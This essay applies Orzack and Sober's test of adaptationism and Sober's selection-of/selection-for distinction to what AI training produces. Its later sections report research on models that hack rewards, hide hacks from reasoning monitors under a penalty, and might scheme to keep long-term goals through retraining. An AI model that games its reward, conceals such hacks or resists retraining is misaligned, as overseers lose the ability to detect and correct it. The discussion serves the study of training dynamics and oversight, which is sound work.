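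A study of one trait can't establish a claim about most traits, so Orzack and Sober proposed collecting 40 or 50 studies of the right kind. If 45 out of 50 supported O, they would accept adaptationism. They expected the project to cost far less than the Human Genome Project and thought biologists might finish it in about ten years. Some of the data already existed. The human sex ratio at the age when reproduction begins matches the predicted optimum, and comparisons of families had found no genetic variation in it, so they considered O reasonable in that case too.

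Zhang (2022), in *Empirical adaptationism revisited*, reports that nobody had conducted the test 28 years after Orzack and Sober proposed it. Zhang also complains that they never justified the number of studies. The number is easy to defend. If 45 out of 50 randomly chosen traits passed, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all traits that would pass would run from about 78% to 97%, which is enough to support the claim that most traits would pass. Choosing the traits at random is much harder than justifying their number.

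### Is the test biased towards selection?

In *Testing adaptationism*, Brandon and Rausher (1996) objected that the test favours selection. If a selection-only model predicts well, Orzack and Sober count it as a success, even though a drift-only model, for example, might have predicted just as well. A fair test would give both models the same chance of success.

The 1994 paper already contains part of a reply. Orzack and Sober mention the geneticist John Gillespie, who showed that a neutral model and a selection model can predict exactly the same distribution of a trait. They conclude that even a perfect fit would not support O in such a case, and that biologists would need more data. But Godfrey-Smith points out that their main statement of the test omits this requirement. Their essay in the 2001 collection is more even-handed. Millstein reports that they test selection against inheritance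 from ancestors, control for each while testing the other, and treat neither as the null hypothesis.

The test can therefore survive the bias objection if it is repaired, and Godfrey-Smith's repair is to compare models of similar complexity. A model that includes drift and genetics as well as selection has more adjustable parameters, so it will usually fit existing data better, but it may do so by fitting accidents of the sample. Godfrey-Smith would fix the number of parameters and ask how best to use them. With three parameters for a wasp's sex ratio, for example, a biologist could use all three for competition for mates, or two for that and one for how reliably a female detects an earlier brood. Empirical adaptationism is supported if, for most traits, the selection-based model fits better than any rival of similar complexity.

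Comparing a selection-only model with other simple models is fairer than asking whether it does well by itself. It also tests something slightly different, because the best of several simple models can still be inaccurate. A selection model could do best in Godfrey-Smith's comparison for *Nasonia* and still fail to establish O.

Brandon and Rausher also objected that optimality and the importance of selection are separate claims, so a test of one should not depend on the other. Orzack and Sober describe a case in which one holds without the other. Each animal has a fixed preference for one of two habitats, offspring inherit their mother's preference, and selection keeps both preferences in the population at a stable ratio. Neither drift nor mutation interferes, yet O is false, because selection doesn't explain why a particular animal prefers one habitat to the other. Godfrey-Smith does not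 count such a population against empirical adaptationism. That seems right if the question is how powerful selection is, since selection alone determines the ratio. Comparing individuals is still worthwhile, because it can reveal a genetic obstacle that doesn't show up in the average.

### Most optimality models have a smaller job

The test does not judge optimality models in general. Potochnik (2008), in *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World*, argues that biologists seldom use them to establish O. In what Potochnik calls the strong use, a biologist claims that the model represents every important influence on the trait, while in the weak use the biologist claims only that it represents selection's role correctly. Biologists also use optimality models early in an investigation to explore what selection could have done.

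The way biologists test their models is evidence for this, because they usually put more effort into checking the assumptions about fitness than into checking whether the trait is exactly optimal. Geoffrey Parker, for instance, studied how long male dung flies wait for females at one cowpat before moving to another. He measured how often females arrived at cowpats of different ages and how long a male took to find a new one. The measurements confirmed that, given the spread of waiting times he had observed, all the males had the same reproductive opportunity, so none would have gained by leaving earlier or later.

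A model can also be useful when its prediction fails. In an earlier study of *Nasonia*, Orzack tested a model that predicted how many sons a second mother should produce, given the relative sizes of her brood and the first mother's. The data fitted poorly. Orzack suggested that a female detects a chemical signal left by the first mother and responds by producing more sons, but imprecisely, and that a small first brood leaves too weak a signal. This explanation still needed its own evidence, but without the optimality model Orzack would not have known which sex ratios needed explaining.

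Potochnik concludes that widespread success in the weak use would show only that U is true of many traits. Orzack and Sober go further and take a correctly predicted trend as support for I. Their reading is reasonable if biologists have ruled out other causes of the trend; otherwise, Potochnik's is safer. On either reading, a long list of useful optimality models is not evidence for O.

### Adding up the results

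Even if every individual test were sound, combining the results would be difficult, and Orzack and Sober acknowledge some of the difficulties. They counted the three *Nasonia* behaviours as one trait because two of them are correlated, but they had no rule for counting two correlated traits when only one is optimal. It is also unclear when to count populations or species separately. If the New Hampshire and Michigan populations of digger wasps were separate cases, they would add one success and one failure.

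Whether selection alone explains a trait can also depend on when the model starts. Suppose drift eliminates the fittest of three variants and selection then spreads the second fittest. Selection is a sufficient explanation if the model starts after the loss, but not if it starts before. Brandon and Rausher proposed starting when all the relevant variants are present. Zhang accepts this for single traits but argues that it makes the results impossible to combine. Around 2003, one population in a laboratory experiment on *E. coli* evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, so a model of that trait would cover less than two decades. A model of how deep-sea fish called coelacanths came to detect a narrow range of blue light would cover about 200 million years, yet the tally would count each as one result. Weighting the results by duration would assume that selection's power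 is spread evenly over time, and any fixed period would be too long for some traits and too short for others.

This is a serious problem for a claim about the share of evolution that selection caused over some period. It is less serious for Orzack and Sober's claim, which is about the proportion of traits for which O is true. Each trait counts once in that proportion, whether it took two decades or 200 million years to evolve.

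Zhang's objection about sampling is harder to answer. To draw a representative sample of beads from a box, a researcher must know what counts as a bead and be able to pick any of them. Biologists have no agreed list of traits. They could count eyes as one trait or count each species' eyes separately, and they can't sample a feature that nobody has identified as a trait. If they sampled only traits that someone has already studied, the result would partly reflect which research had received funding.

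DiFrisco and Ramsey (2023), in *Adaptationism and Trait Individuation*, add that whether adaptationism is true can depend on how we divide organisms into traits. For example, Lewens describes an animal that runs on its hind legs. Its limbs are optimal if limb length counts as one trait, but not if its forelimbs count as a separate trait.

Zhang also doubts that the total would be worth knowing, and compares it to the centre of gravity of all the socks on Earth. Biologists can test whether selection explains a particular trait without adding up the results, and the total would not help to explain any of those traits. Zhang does not object to generalisations such as Allen's rule, which holds that warm-blooded animals in colder climates tend to have shorter ears, tails and other protruding parts. The rule covers specific traits, and biologists have reason to expect it because shorter parts lose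 less heat.

Orzack and Sober's tally could avoid much of the sampling problem in the same way if it covered only one trait in one group, such as sex ratios in parasitic wasps. Sex ratio is a clearly defined trait, and biologists could choose species at random from a list. They would still have to allow for shared ancestry, and the result would apply only to that trait in that group.

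## Apply the distinctions to what AI training produces

AI developers also need to know whether training favoured a behaviour because of its effects or produced it as a by-product of something else. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program or another model gives each answer a score called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward is one kind of training objective, the quantity that training changes a model to improve.

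A model in training doesn't reproduce or belong to a population, so it is not obvious that training is selection. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur 2026) argues that selection requires neither. On this account, a system undergoes cumulative selection if its features vary randomly, some of its states last longer than others, and each state lasts about as long as the ones just before it. Arthur's example is a single lock with 23 letter wheels. Someone who spun every wheel once a second would need about 10²⁵ years to hit a given phrase, but someone who kept each correct letter and spun only the rest would need about ten minutes. Sober's toy, a sieve that sorts beads, doesn't meet the definition because it generates no new variation.

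Arthur counts gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, as cumulative selection. It changes the network's parameters *s* by the rule *s* → *s* − *η*∇*L*, where *L* is the loss, a measure of error, ∇*L* is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and *η* is a small step size. Each step uses a random sample of the data, so the parameters vary. They change quickly far from the optimum and slowly near it, and small steps keep each state close to the last.

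One objection is that these changes aren't random, because the gradient points them towards improvement. Arthur replies that admitting biased search does little harm, and compares it to selective breeding, which meets Lewontin's conditions for evolution though nobody calls it natural selection. The comparison is loose, because a breeder chooses among puppies but not their mutations, whereas the gradient determines the change itself. Persistence is also an unreliable sign of success, since a network can perform badly while sitting on a plateau where the gradient is almost zero. Particular traits are easier to judge if we treat the model's possible answers as the population and ask which ones training makes more probable.

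### An equation for "selection of"

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, do this for language models. Each member of their population is a prompt paired with an answer. Let *s* be the pair's score for some trait, such as 1 if the answer flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. Let *ω* be the pair's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The new average of the trait is the old average of *ωs*. Because the probabilities still add up to 1, *ω* averages 1, and the change in the trait is

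Δ*T* = E[*ωs*] − E[*s*] = E[*ωs*] − E[*ω*]E[*s*] = Cov(*ω*, *s*).

So the average changes by the covariance between having the trait and gaining probability. This is the first term of the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe evolution. The second term, E[*ω*Δ*s*], covers traits whose score can change while the answer stays the same, such as activity inside the network. That term is zero for flattery, because a text is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it.

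Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and flattery occurs in 80% of the correct answers and 20% of the incorrect ones. One training step rewards correctness, weighting correct answers by 1.5 and incorrect ones by 0.5. An alternative step rewards flattery, weighting flattering answers by 1.3 and the rest by 0.7.

| Answer | Before | After rewarding correctness | After rewarding flattery |
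|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, flattering | 40% | 60% | 52% |
| Correct, plain | 10% | 15% | 7% |
| Incorrect, flattering | 10% | 5% | 13% |
| Incorrect, plain | 40% | 20% | 28% |
| All flattering | 50% | 65% | 65% |

In both cases, flattery rises by 15 points and its covariance with *ω* is 0.15. The covariance therefore measures selection *of* flattery, in Sober's sense that flattering answers do better on average, but doesn't show whether there was selection *for* it. Soubki and colleagues draw the parallel with evolution but don't use Sober's distinction.

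Among correct answers, the share that contain flattery stays at 80% when the reward is for correctness and rises to 88% when it is for flattery, which distinguishes the two cases. A developer can also remove the flattery from an answer, leave everything else unchanged, and rerun the reward function, a kind of experiment biologists can rarely do.

The covariance also includes chance, because it is calculated from the actual change in each answer's probability, while Sober's definition concerns expected success. If a developer assigned rewards at random, most traits would still have some covariance with *ω* in any one step, much as neutral variants drift in a population.

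### When following a hint pays

Soubki and colleagues call a trait a hitchhiker if the reward doesn't explicitly target it but training changes its frequency by redistributing probability among answers. They first simulated 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each. Every answer had a hidden quality that determined its chance of reward, and the trait was correlated with quality but had no effect on reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. This is selection of a trait without selection for it, and the causes are certain because the researchers built them into the simulation.

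Their main experiment is harder to classify. A small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, answered arithmetic questions with four options, one of which the user suggested. Only correct answers earned reward. The suggestions were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the condition, and a control group saw no suggestions. The researchers did three training runs per condition. They then tested each model on 512 questions with wrong suggestions, checking whether it changed its answer when they changed the suggestion.

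Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time came to follow almost every wrong hint. Models whose hints were right 10% or 25% of the time, and models trained without hints, ended up almost unaffected by hints. The Price equation accounted for the changes to within 0.033, on a scale where 1 is a change from ignoring every wrong hint to following every one.

The reward function has no term for hints, so following them meets the researchers' definition of hitchhiking. By Sober's test, though, there was selection for following hints. A model that can't do the sum would be right 25% of the time by guessing among the four options, so it doubles its expected reward by copying hints that are right half the time. The results fit this explanation, since a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess. Following *wrong* hints, which gets no reward, was a byproduct,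 apparently because the model couldn't tell good hints from bad ones, much as the frog can't tell flies from pellets.

The difference affects the remedy. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer shows the unwanted trait. The model can drop a trait that merely accompanies good answers and lose little reward. But if the trait is how the model gets its answers right, the penalty works against the reward, and it may be better to change the training data so that the trait no longer earns reward, as happened when the hints were no better than guesses.

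The paper's opening analogy has a similar problem. Male long-tailed widowbirds have tail feathers about half a metre long. Soubki and colleagues say that long tails are correlated with fitness but don't cause it. Yet they also report that when Malte Andersson glued extra feathers onto some males' tails in 1982, those males had more mating success, and he found no evidence that the longer tails made it harder to hold territory. The experiment is evidence of selection *for* long tails, because females preferred them, although mating success doesn't guarantee surviving offspring. Dmitry Belyaev's foxes, which the paper also mentions, are a better example of traits that were produced without being selected for. Belyaev bred them only for tameness, and within a few generations they also had floppy ears and spotted coats.

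Soubki and colleagues also tracked features inside a network while it trained on arithmetic word problems. Features that initially correlated with high reward generally became more active, and the equation's estimates correlated with the measured changes at 0.98. Nobody altered the features to see whether they affected the answers, so this again shows only selection of the features.

The Price equation explains a change after it has happened, because calculating *ω* requires both the old and the new model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a way to forecast changes by combining a behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning with its selective advantage, which is how many standard deviations its average reward lies above that of the alternatives. Beam's developers found that this predicted changes more accurately than the starting frequency alone, and they compared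 predicted with actual gains over 318 training runs. Selective advantage also compares averages, so a good forecast doesn't show that the behaviour itself earned the reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) addresses the causes more directly, with a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

### Different motives, same reward

Knowing what produced an AI's answers helps us predict what it will do in new situations. Some AI safety researchers make such predictions with the behavioural selection model, a causal graph in which a motive inside the AI leads to actions, the actions have results, the results determine the reward, and the reward strengthens whatever motive led to the actions. To find out how strongly training favours a motive, we trace how much the actions it leads to increase its influence over the finished AI.

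An AI rewarded for writing code that passes tests and pleases an automated judge might want reward for its own sake. It might instead want something in the distant future, such as a world full of paperclips, and seek reward now so that training leaves that goal in place. Or it might have a patchwork of narrow motives, such as passing tests in one setting and flattering the judge in another. If all three versions are competent, they write the same code and get the same reward, so selection on behaviour can't favour one over the others.

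This differs from the frog's case, where there is one snapping mechanism and philosophers disagree about how to describe what it catches. The motives are different mechanisms, and a particular AI may have only one of them. Which one it has depends on which motives were available for training to strengthen. That depends partly on what the model learned from imitating human text and on which motives are simplest for a network to represent. Biologists would call these questions about variation and constraint.

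A developer can try to distinguish the motives by credibly offering high reward for a harmful act. An AI that wants reward should accept, while one protecting a long-term goal should refuse, because accepting would prompt the developers to retrain it. Apollo Research and OpenAI used a different test. They gave models invented documents about the preferences of the grader and of another authority, such as the user or the law, then checked whom the models tried to please after different amounts of reinforcement learning. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a blog post by vigji (2026), repeated the test on the open model Olmo 3 and didn't reproduce the original result. One negative result doesn't refute the original study, but it is a reason not to assume that rewarding a model always makes it want reward.

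Critics of the behavioural selection model point out that the first dangerous AIs will probably be far from optimal at earning reward, so the AIs' starting point may matter more than which motives would earn the most. The model's proponents largely agree. Current models probably finish training without using some cheats that would have earned reward, because they never tried them. Others argue that scheming is likely because so many different long-term goals would lead to it. Critics seem right to reply that the number of possible goals means little without evidence about which ones neural networks tend to acquire.

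Critics also say the model leaves out reflection, since a capable AI might think about its motives and revise them. Proponents accept that reflection could turn out to be the main influence. Developers also shape motives directly by training on descriptions of the character they want. Proponents answer that this can be treated as a more complicated form of selection. That may be true, but if everything that shapes a motive counts as selection, the claim that selection shaped it rules out very little.

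### Fitness is not a target

People often argue that evolution optimised humans for leaving descendants, yet humans invented contraception, so AIs may likewise disregard their training objective. One reply is that fitness measures how strongly selection is acting on a trait and is not the target of selection. In England, selection favoured light moths, then dark ones when soot blackened the cities, then light ones again when the air cleared. Fitness rose each time, even though the colour being selected for had reversed. On this view, humans still mostly have the drives that evolution favoured, and an AI whose objective stays fixed should be even more likely to keep doing what it was trained to do.

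The point about fitness agrees with Sober's view that an organism's overall fitness only summarises the traits that cause its success. The conclusion about AI doesn't follow so easily, because several traits may produce the behaviour that a fixed objective rewards. In one experiment, researchers trained a simulated mouse in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. Training had reinforced going to that corner, and the mouse still went there when the researchers moved the cheese elsewhere.

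Critics also point out that a man could have hundreds of children with little effort by donating to sperm banks, yet hardly anyone tries to. The reply is that sperm banks didn't exist when human drives evolved, so there was no selection for using them. That explains the behaviour, but the example is no less worrying for someone who hopes an AI will pursue its objective in circumstances that training never included.

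### A penalty that hid the cheating

Developers can also select for something other than what they want. Reward hacking means getting reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch such hacks. Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, that applied a penalty for hacking to this written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

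Over the run, hacking-related terms in the reasoning fell by 61%, but features of the solutions associated with hacking rose by 26%. The share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks rose in proportion to those features, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

In Sober's terms, there was selection against *talking about* hacks. A model can avoid that penalty by not hacking or by hacking silently, and silent hacking also keeps the reward for the hack. The developers presumably wanted selection against hacking, and since hacking and talking about it usually went together, a drop in the talk could easily have looked like success. In a similar run after Google removed the reasoning from view, talk about hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence, though the run was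 small.

### Does the objective alone explain the network?

Even when we know what training selected for, we may not know how much of a model's behaviour selection explains. Orzack and Sober's three propositions apply to this question fairly directly. U is the claim that the training objective played some role in a behaviour. I is the claim that it was an important cause. O is the claim that the objective is enough to explain the behaviour and that no available alternative would have done better.

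*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) comes close to an optimality model of a trained network. In-context learning is when a model uses the information in its prompt to improve its predictions. The study compares a memorising strategy, which relies on the tasks the network saw in training, with a generalising strategy, which also works on new tasks. It predicts the network's behaviour by rational analysis, a method from cognitive science that works out how a learner *should* behave given its goals, environment and computational limits. The analysis favours strategies that fit the training data and penalises complexity.

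Success on these terms supports I. It isn't enough to support O, because the objective alone doesn't explain the network's behaviour. Networks sometimes generalise first and memorise later, which the study calls transient generalisation. Memorising fits the training tasks better, so if only the loss mattered, the network should memorise as soon as it could. To predict transient generalisation, the model must also include a penalty for complexity. A defender of O could treat this penalty as a fixed background fact, like a wasp's need to fly, but would need independent evidence for it.

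O also requires individuals to fit the prediction equally well, and the closest equivalent of an individual wasp is a separate training run with different random starting parameters. If some runs produced pure memorisers and others pure generalisers, their average could still match a predicted mixture, but something other than the objective would have determined which networks memorised and which generalised. A close fit between the prediction and the average of several runs would therefore support I without showing whether O is true.

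### Adaptationism about trained models

Godfrey-Smith's three kinds of adaptationism concern organisms, but each has a counterpart for AI. The empirical counterpart is the claim that the training objective alone predicts and explains most of what trained models do. The explanatory counterpart is the claim that the central problem is to explain why these models seem purposeful, and that optimisation for the objective is the answer. The methodological counterpart is the advice that researchers begin studying any behaviour by asking how it could have improved the model's score.

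Whether the empirical claim holds depends on which stage of training it covers. Before reinforcement learning, developers usually put a model through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers. Researchers at Google DeepMind argue in *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* that changes at this earlier stage can have a large effect on the model's behaviour. If so, the reward may explain little about Gemini's safety. But imitation also has a training objective, so the finding counts only against the claim that the reward explains Gemini's safety, not against the broader claim that some training objective does. The broader claim is harder to refute and less informative, because a model that learned a habit by copying examples may have it only because the people who wrote the examples did.

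The methodological advice to look for a reward first seems reasonable, since a developer can often rerun the reward function on altered answers and quickly learn whether a behaviour increases the reward. But a researcher who used it to rule out other explanations would look in the wrong place for the causes of habits that came from the training examples or the network's random starting weights.
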